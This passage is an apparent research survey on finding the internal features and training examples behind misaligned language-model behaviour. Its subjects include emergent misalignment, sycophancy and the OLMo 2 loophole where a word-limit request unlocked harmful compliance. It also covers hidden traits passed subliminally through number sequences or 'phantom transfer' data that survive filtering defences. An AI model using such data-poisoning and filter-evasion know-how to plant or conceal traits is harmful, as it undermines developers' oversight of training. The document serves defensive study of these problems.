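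Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing does show where the model carries information about a fact, but that an edit can override that information from elsewhere in the model. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism by showing that an edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to patching one direction. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

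A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a misbehavior came from. If a developer changes layer 12 and a model stops flattering users, the same change might also have worked at layer 8 or 20. Trying those layers too would help show whether layer 12 is special. For the same reason, a developer who only wants to suppress the behavior should compare several places to intervene rather than rely on tracing to choose one.

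### Tracing misaligned answers

A fact usually has one right next word, while a misaligned answer may run to hundreds of tokens and take many forms. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, dealt with this by measuring the loss on a whole answer. They started with a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to the same prompts. They then estimated how much each sparse autoencoder latent had contributed to each answer:

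$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $a$ is the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many other prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. This is attribution patching with the average activation as the replacement. A latent scores high if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely.

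The method subtracts the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's score. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on that prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. The method can therefore find latents that a suspiciousness score would miss.

To check the estimates, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents with the largest differences in score and strengthened or suppressed each one while a model generated new answers. Changing many of these latents made an aligned model more misaligned or the misaligned model less so. These latents had such effects more often, and had a larger average effect, than the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. The same was true in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

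Of the latents tested, the same one had the largest effect in both experiments. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. It responds most strongly to heated political writing, and strengthening it makes a model's answers aggressive and extreme.

This is good evidence that the latent can produce misaligned answers, but weaker evidence that it produced the original ones, because strengthening a latent may push activations beyond their normal range. Patrawala and colleagues note that steering a model this way often takes extreme amplification. Suppressing latents in the misaligned model is the more relevant test because it shows whether the behavior depends on them at their normal strength.

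## Linking internal features to the examples that taught them

Steering an internal feature can show that a model's misbehavior depends on it, but to keep the misbehavior out of the next model, a developer needs to know which training examples to change. Investigators can first find a feature that controls the behavior, then look for the training examples that activate or strengthen it.

### Finding features that training changed

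Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. Wang and colleagues used it to find the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of the base model, then narrowed these down:

1. They ran 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers through the model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated each latent's average activation in both.
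2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these latents at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tested those 40 at 15 strengths, using the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

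Each latent's number is its rank in step 2. The toxic persona is #10, so nine latents increased more but had less effect on misalignment. The rest of the final ten ranked between 31st and 573rd, so the researchers would have missed them if they had steered only the top 30.

To interpret latent #10, Wang and colleagues read the texts that activate it most. In web text, these were mostly quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, many were prompts telling the model to play a character with no rules. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. Those characters also misbehave in other ways, so the model does too. Supporting this, steering the original model with latent #10 improved its predictions on all the bad-advice datasets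 and worsened them on almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening the latent is therefore one way for training to reduce the loss on bad advice.

The ranking relied on prompts already known to reveal the misbehavior. When Wang and colleagues used examples from the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent fell to 58th out of 2.1 million, and two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. A rank of 58th is still very high, but an investigator who didn't know what to look for would have had to interpret 57 other latents first.

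The researchers linked latent #10 to the data by training models on mixtures with different shares of bad examples. The latent's activation grew with the share of bad examples and had already increased substantially at 5%, when measured misalignment was still zero. This is good evidence that the bad examples as a group strengthen the latent, but the researchers did not trace it to individual examples.

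### When the largest change is not the cause

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who had both worked on that study, later objected to how it chose candidate latents. The latents that change most need not cause the behavior, so the ones that do may never be tested by steering. Diffing also requires a closely related model without the behavior, which an investigator may not have.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected latents by attribution, which did better than activation differences in their steering tests. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes many latents for unrelated reasons. But attribution needs examples of the misbehavior to start from. The researchers tested their latents only by steering and did not trace them to training data.

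*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection. The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Among the 200 latents that increased most in each case, the size of the increase did not correlate with the effect of steering.

Descriptions of what the latents respond to were more useful. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 latents whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as jailbreaks or manipulation, and 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned. In the three models where they also tried random latents from the top 200, the best misalignment rate averaged at most 0.2% for the random latents and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. However, an investigator who chooses latents by description may overlook a cause whose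 description doesn't suggest misalignment.

Steering with one latent made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the worst fine-tuned version. Here too, suppressing latents in the misaligned models is the more relevant test. In Gemma 2 9B, suppressing one latent reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects. But in both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the latent that had induced the most misalignment in that model did not work across subjects, so a latent that can induce misalignment is evidently not always the one causing it in a fine-tuned model.

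A model may also learn the same behavior through a different feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model penalized for using a trait's direction during training learned to represent the trait along other directions. So even a feature that a finished model depends on may not have been necessary for learning the behavior. However, the paper's own method, which removes the directions completely, still worked after a second pass through the data.

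### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model may have no latent for something that only the fine-tuned model represents. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of latents for both models and giving each latent a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction is much longer in one model than in the other, the latent is specific to that model.

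Standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. They learn to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, and a small, rare difference between the models adds little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the latents for differences and add a term to the error:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \rVert^2$$

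Here $a$ and $b$ are activations from the base and fine-tuned models, $z_\Delta$ is the activity of the reserved latents, and the two matrices $W$ convert latents back into activations. The term is small only if the reserved latents explain the difference between the models.

The researchers tested the method on ten models with planted behaviors. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one had learned to conceal a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The researchers examined only three latents per model, and in all ten models they found one related to the planted behavior. The best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six. When they compared a model with an identical copy, no latent stood out, so the method doesn't seem to report differences that aren't there.

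The perfect score is slightly too high, because steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and steering the base model made it express fondness for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Kassem and colleagues checked their latents by steering and by reading the texts that activate them. They did no retraining, so their results identify features but not the training examples that taught them.

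### Traces that narrow training leaves behind

Planted behaviors can also be unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When they added this difference to the activations of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

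They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With up to five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning because the traces look like overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always favoring it. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The same doubt applies to Delta-Crosscoder, because its ten test models have the same kinds of planted behavior.

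In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more systematically by training 61 models of about a billion parameters to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

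How easily interpretability methods could find a quirk still varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the model family. The most realistic method, which works the quirk into the model's original DPO data, often made the quirk harder to find. Training a second model on the first one's answers usually made it much harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Larger models may behave differently, but success rates on narrowly fine-tuned models probably overstate how well the first step works on ordinary models.

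### From a feature to its training examples

Once investigators have a direction that represents the behavior, they can score training examples against it. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. A common way to calculate one is to take the average activation on responses that show the trait and subtract the average on responses that don't. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, scored training examples with a *projection difference*:

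$$s = v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$$

In this formula, $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ is the activation, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response in the training data and $y'$ is the response the model would have given without training on that data. The subtraction matters because training on a sycophantic example changes a model little if it already answers sycophantically. A faster version, the *vector filter*, leaves out $y'$ and uses only $v \cdot a(x, y)$.

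These scores measure resemblance to the trait and don't estimate the effect of training. *Concept Influence* describes a method of the same name that does, by changing the query of an influence function. Instead of an example's effect on the loss for a particular answer, the method estimates its effect on the model's activation along the chosen direction:

$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

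Only the first factor is new, and it matters when an answer mentions things unrelated to the misbehavior. In one test, a fine-tuned model advised a user seeking revenge to buy a weapon on the black market, and its answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest ranks to features concerning legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave them to features concerning slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

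The paper also relates the simpler scores to the full formula. Replacing both the Hessian and the matrix that relates the training example to the test prompt with identity matrices leaves the product of $v$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. This product is roughly proportional to the projection difference. The simple scores therefore ignore how training on one input changes the model's response to another.

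The researchers tested the link to data by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each with half harmless and half bad examples. The bad examples were strange opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in math problems. They ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. A language model judged how evil the resulting models were.

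Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models substantially less evil, and removing the lowest-scoring ones made them more so. Since both removals shrink the training set, its size can't explain the opposite results. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

| Method | What it calculates | Time |
|---|---|---|
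| Vector filter | Activations | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activations and the model's own responses | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | Gradients | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two methods exclude the work of approximating the Hessian. The faster methods did well when the bad examples resembled the behavior being measured. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, because a wrong calculation doesn't look evil even if training on it makes a model more evil.

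The researchers also tested a natural dataset of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on all of it raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave scores of 0.8 and 67. This result is useful for a developer choosing data, but it is weak evidence about causes because the evil scores are all very low. Some of the reduction may also come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

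### A safety failure in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a misbehavior that nobody deliberately introduced. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the original request, but complied 95% of the time when the request included "(no more than 50 words)". Other formatting requests had a similar effect, which was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

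Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful prompts with formatting requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model sometimes answered. They ran both models' responses through the SFT model and averaged its activations over each response. Subtracting one average from the other gave a vector for the change in behavior. They did the same with the preferred and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 DPO pairs:

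$$b = \text{mean}\big[a(x, y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(x, y_{\text{SFT}})\big] \qquad d_i = a(x_i, y_i^{\text{preferred}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_i$. A pair ranks high if moving from its rejected response to its preferred one changes the activations in the same direction as the misbehavior does. As a check, they added $b$ to the SFT model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only those that included a formatting request.

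In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or harmful request and the rejected one refused. One preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal was the preferred response. The dataset was evidently training models both to comply with such requests and to refuse them. Its makers had GPT-4o grade responses from several models and used the highest-scoring one as the preferred response, so the contradiction may come from inconsistent grading.

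The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model:

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with responses from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The researchers also removed random pairs as a control. This retraining test supports the claim that the flagged pairs caused much of the misbehavior. Ranking the pairs with an AI judge or with LESS, the gradient method, worked less well than the probe at this size, but better when they removed the fewest pairs.

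The two larger reductions are weaker evidence about the cause. Part of the 78% reduction comes from new training against the behavior, as with the swapped Gemini responses. Removing four source models takes out much more data than the first test, which removed 8% of the pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain a response from at least one of the four. Filtering and swapping both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered its math score.

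Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking all the pairs costs $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These estimates leave out the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts and had a judge score 3.2 million responses, over four times as many as judging the whole dataset would take. A smaller search might have been enough, but the probe is cheap mainly for an investigator who already has good examples of the misbehavior.

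Refusal may also be an unusually favorable case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes trials on Olmo 3 in which behaviors generally survived the removal of suspect data, with refusal as the main exception.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Researchers can also compare preferred and rejected responses before training, even when they have no known misbehavior to search for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) run both responses in each pair through a model and use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are significantly more common in one group. DPO may strengthen the features that are more common in the preferred responses. Goodfire's summary of this research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that predictions made this way explained 90% of the variation in what models learned.

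The researchers applied the method to Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. Training on Dolci improved models' general abilities but made them more likely to answer harmful requests. Many of the pairs responsible presented the request as fiction. One prompt described a world without ethics and asked the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer, and the preferred response did so. After training on corrected data, a model refused such requests again, so retraining supports this link too. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made the dataset, says more cautiously that Goodfire traced part of the problem to these examples.

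The method also revealed lessons that nobody would have thought to test for. Some pairs taught models to write enthusiastic stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Others taught them to invent web links or to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire could only partly correct the invented links and the flattery.

To test the method on a behavior with a known cause, the researchers planted references to goblins in the training data, after OpenAI's experience with GPT-5. They altered the data for 5% of the prompts, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. The method identified the feature, and all four remedies reduced the mentions.

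Of the four remedies, only filtering removes training text. The other three steer the activations during training, subtract a feature's score from the reward, or add a prompt asking for the unwanted trait so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. If these work, the researchers have identified the right feature, but not necessarily the examples that taught it. Filtering tests whether the removed text taught the trait. Bhalla and colleagues found it less reliable for broad traits that show up throughout a response, as one would expect if the cause is spread across many examples.

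### Where persona features come from

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already had, the persona must have come from earlier training. Vetter and colleagues looked for its source in one million web documents from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining data. They used Dolma 3 as a substitute because the developers of the four models they studied have not published the pretraining data. For each of 23 features that could induce misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation.

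The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, political blog posts and fan pages about fictional characters. Those for features related to sarcasm had little in common except a mocking tone. If these features did come from such text, a filter for harmful subjects would miss much of it.

A high activation shows that the model recognizes something in a document, but not that it learned the feature there. As a partial test, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The feature's activation increased in 21 of 23 cases, so training on these documents can strengthen the features. However, the features already existed before this fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show where they came from.

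The researchers then tested whether the documents could make a model misaligned. They chose three features and generated a matching user prompt for each of 1,000 documents, so that the document became the assistant's response. In one version, GPT-4o-mini only tidied up the text. In another, it used the document as inspiration for a new prompt and response. A control used new pairs inspired by random documents. These are the misalignment rates for the two Gemma models at the same learning rate:

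| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied up | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| New pairs inspired by those documents | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| New pairs inspired by random documents | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment. It also made 32% of answers incoherent for Gemma 3 and 73% for Gemma 2, so even the low rates in the first row are doubtful. The new pairs caused more misalignment with far less incoherence. They also caused misalignment when the researchers trained one Gemma model on pairs based on the other's feature. Since random documents had a smaller effect, the content of the selected documents matters.

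Vetter and colleagues can't yet tell whether the new pairs work because they read like real exchanges with an assistant or because a language model wrote them. They suggest that such pairs teach the model to use an existing persona when it acts as the assistant, rather than create a new one. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data barely activated the toxic persona latent, which is compatible with this idea.

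The link to pretraining therefore remains a correlation, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. Testing whether it is causal would require adding or removing such documents during pretraining or midtraining, which they lacked the resources to do.

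## How often the responsible data is found

Attribution methods list suspect training examples, and retraining the model without those examples tests whether the list is right. Tests on many behaviors have had results ranging from complete success to no better than deleting examples at random. The results depend largely on whether someone reading the data could recognize the cause, and on how many examples share it.

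### A planted cause that anyone can read

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee began with a case that should be easy. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. When they then asked the model eight general questions 100 times each, 18.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The researchers ranked the training examples with four methods and, for each method, retrained the model without the top 6,000. EK-FAC is the influence function with a simplified Hessian. The activation method checks whether fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on prompts that elicit the behavior. The probe is a classifier trained on activations to recognize responses that show the behavior. The judge is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, that reads and scores each example.

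| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Share that were financial advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

Random deletion lowered the rate even though half of the remaining data was still bad advice, perhaps because the model trained on less data. EK-FAC did only 1.8 points better. If all 800 answers per model are counted, that difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

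The judge had an easier task than EK-FAC. Half of the data was bad financial advice, so a judge that could recognize bad advice could sort the examples almost perfectly without any information about the trained model. EK-FAC had to separate the two halves using gradients, which also reflect an example's wording and length, and it tends to underrate examples with thousands of near-duplicates.

The activation method removed slightly fewer finance examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, possibly because the examples it removed were more harmful. However, Rosser and Lee give only one rate per method, so variation between training runs could explain part of the difference.

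Gradients did better in a similar test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. On an even mixture of good and bad advice, the classifier WildGuard scored 0.9998 at separating the two and EK-FAC scored 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. The bad examples that EK-FAC missed may have had little effect. The choice of query may also have helped. The researchers used both aligned and misaligned answers to the same questions and gave them opposite signs, which cancels out what all the answers share, such as being advice in English.

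### Seven behaviors from ordinary training

Rosser and Lee then applied their methods to behaviors that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned the midtrained checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

They chose seven behaviors that seemed more common after SFT:

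- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical theories
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

For each behavior and each method, the researchers retrained the model without the highest-ranked 10% of examples, then without the top 25%. Refusal was the only behavior that reliably fell by more than it did after random deletion.

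Removing 2,500 examples did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. This result is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of all the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

After the researchers removed the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical theories, the model cited such theories less. But it also scored like the midtrained model on every other behavior, so this training run had evidently failed to turn it into an assistant. Anyone who measured only the target behavior would have wrongly concluded that the probe had found the cause.

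The researchers also fine-tuned the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and on reasoning and science problems alone. Every behavior except refusal still appeared, although the tendencies to use bold type and validate feelings were weaker. Coding problems can hardly contain many discussions of politics or feelings, so the training examples that seem most obviously responsible aren't necessary for these behaviors.

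Editing the data worked no better than deleting it. When the researchers removed the asterisks that mark bold type from the training data, the model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

The examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal are very likely a cause of it. Removing them reduced refusal. The model didn't learn to refuse from coding problems alone, but when the researchers added the 25% of examples ranked highest, refusal came back and was stronger than in the model trained without the top 10%.

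### Taught in fine-tuning or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviors that survived. SFT may teach them through weak signals in nearly all the examples. Or the model may have learned them in midtraining as parts of an assistant character that almost any assistant data then brings out.

The researchers lean toward the idea that the model already had this character before fine-tuning. The SFT data reuses content from Tülu 3, an instruction dataset that is also in Olmo 3's midtraining data. When they started the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model without further training. For some behaviors this closed the whole gap between the two models, but it had no effect on refusal.

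If midtraining taught these behaviors, the SFT data is the wrong place to search for the cause, and deletion should work better on a model that skipped midtraining. Rosser and Lee tried this with two behaviors. Deletion worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but less well than they had expected, so weak signals in the SFT data may also contribute. Midtraining alone doesn't easily explain validating feelings, because another of their tests suggested that SFT had taught it.

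The reduced training run is the main weakness of the study. The resulting model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model and 98% for the published Olmo 3. Much of the measured change may therefore come from the model learning to stay on task, which almost any assistant data would teach. Full fine-tuning on a hundred times as much data might teach behaviors that the reduced run only brought out.

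Readers of the post raised other objections. One reported a quick replication, done with Claude, in which removing bold type from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. In this replication, the midtrained model used bold in 69% of its answers to chat-formatted prompts, compared with the 29% that Rosser and Lee had measured. If the higher figure is right, the model had much less bold type left to learn from SFT, though the reader warned that the replication might differ from the original in subtle ways. Another reader noted that Olmo's midtraining data already resembles its SFT data. The team agreed, and also accepted that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

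### Bad examples with unequal effects

Even when all the training data is bad, some examples can matter more than others. The researchers behind *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tested this by fine-tuning another version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They removed a fifth of the data in several ways and trained 12 models for each, varying the starting weights and the order of the examples:

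| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | 47% |

The influence scores measure a real effect that a harmfulness rating largely misses. Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement from removing the most influential ones. But removing the most influential fifth eliminated only five of the 45 points.

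Another experiment shows why it didn't achieve more. A random 5% of the data, fewer than 300 examples, produced about as much misalignment as the full set. Almost any part of the data is enough to cause the misalignment, just as either of two duplicate examples would be. The root cause is the bad advice as a whole, and an investigator would have to delete nearly all of it to prevent the misalignment.

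Diluting the bad examples may reduce their effect more than one would expect from their number. In Rosser and Lee's test, the judge missed 163 examples of risky financial advice, but they had no measurable effect among more than 5,800 ordinary conversations. This test used different data and a different evaluation, but the share of bad examples seems to matter as well as their number.

The scores don't transfer well between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores generally had less effect than filtering it with Olmo's own. An investigator therefore can't rely on a small model to find the examples that most affect a large one.

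The researchers couldn't say why some examples matter more. Influential examples had only a moderate tendency to be overconfident and clearly wrong. They may also teach the narrow task better. Models trained on only the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that influence functions identify relevant pretraining examples on average, but the kind and number of relevant examples varied with the phenomenon, the size of the model and the method. A sensible-looking example at the top of one ranked list is therefore weak evidence that the next list will be as good.

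### Good examples that cause bad behavior

A judge that reads the training data to find the cause of misaligned behavior relies on the responsible data looking bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where that data doesn't look bad. For example, a model trained on sound advice to keep research data so that others can check the results may also give that advice about a mobile app's private user data, where it is unsound.

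They fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples from each of three subjects. A judge model had checked the examples and rejected the few that it considered misaligned. These are the ranges across the four models:

| Subject of the training examples | Subject of the test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
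| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The misbehavior was mostly confined to the matching subject. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model exceeded 2%, so a general safety test would probably have missed it.

These rates probably overstate the danger of ordinary data, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples. When they reworded the questions, misalignment fell but didn't disappear. They also found the effect in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. They picked out 391 harmless questions that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. When asked to choose between groups of people, models trained on these questions gave more misaligned answers than models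 trained on 391 random Dolly examples, which supports the claim that these questions were responsible.

Reading each example for harmful content would find nothing here. Comparing activations might identify the responsible examples, because the training and test questions had very similar activations before fine-tuning. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment usually fell, which is evidence that the similarity helps cause misalignment. They didn't test any attribution methods, so we don't know whether one would rank the responsible examples first.

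Adding data worked better than deletion had elsewhere, but only when the data concerned the right subject. Up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce the privacy problem, while 50 good examples about privacy returned its rate to the original level. A developer therefore has to know where the problem is before adding examples.

### Traits without visible evidence

In subliminal learning, the training data doesn't mention the subject of the trait. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a model told to love owls generated sequences of numbers. A second model expressed a much stronger preference for owls after training on these sequences. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

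In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a judge flagged every example in which a teacher model showed an unusual trait. Removing all of these examples didn't significantly change how often the student models confessed to the trait. One trait appeared openly in only six examples, less than 0.02% of the data.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure with records of agents carrying out tasks. After a keyword filter, an auditing model found only one more record to remove out of 1,200. Removing it didn't reduce the unsafe behavior, which occurred at an average rate of 41.8% over three training runs without the record and 35.5% with it.

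In one of the three runs, removing that single record raised the rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. The researchers attribute the increase to the large variation between runs. This is much more plausible than the conclusion someone might draw after training only once, that the record had been protecting the model.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction in the activations carries the trait in two open models. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), individual examples vary in how much they favor the trait, but on average they push the model toward it, and these small pushes accumulate during training. If this is right, the cause is spread across many examples, and there may be no small set responsible for the trait.

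An investigator may still be able to tell that the dataset as a whole carries a trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector gives each example a score with a standard deviation of 1, and that the trait raises the average score by 0.05. The best cutoff would classify a single example correctly only about 51% of the time. But the average of 4,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.016, so the dataset's average would be about three standard errors above what it would be without the trait.

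### Detecting and removing a hidden trait

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, created a harder test for investigators. Their datasets pass on a hidden trait, such as a fondness for Catholicism, even when the teacher and student are different kinds of model. The trait survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for the trait in the dataset as a whole. They used a text-embedding model and calculated

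$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,a) \in D} \big[\phi(a) - \bar{\phi}_{\text{clean}}(q)\big]$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the embedding of a response $a$ in the suspect dataset $D$, and $\bar{\phi}_{\text{clean}}(q)$ is the average embedding of clean models' responses to the same prompt $q$. The subtraction removes the prompt's topic. The researchers then listed the 20 terms whose embeddings were closest to the result. For one dataset with a hidden bias in favor of the United Kingdom, a similar calculation returned words such as "telly" and "bloke".

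When a clean version of the teacher was available, at least one of the 20 terms was related to the hidden trait in 97% of cases, and terms related to a different trait appeared in 7%. When the teacher was unknown and other models had to be used for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%. The correlation between detected and actual traits was 0.83 with the clean version and 0.46 with the other models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

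The method is useful for a laboratory auditing its own data, but it detects a dataset's subject rather than its attitude toward that subject, so a dataset that argues against Catholicism might look the same as one that favors it. Every dataset in the test carried exactly one trait throughout, and a partly affected dataset would be harder to recognize. The method also doesn't identify which examples to remove.

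Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, had more success with removal. For each affected response they had a clean version, so they could replace examples instead of deleting them. They replaced 1% of the dataset, using different methods to choose the examples, and measured how often the retrained model mentioned the subject of the trait:

| How the 1% was chosen | Rate of mentions after retraining |
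|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

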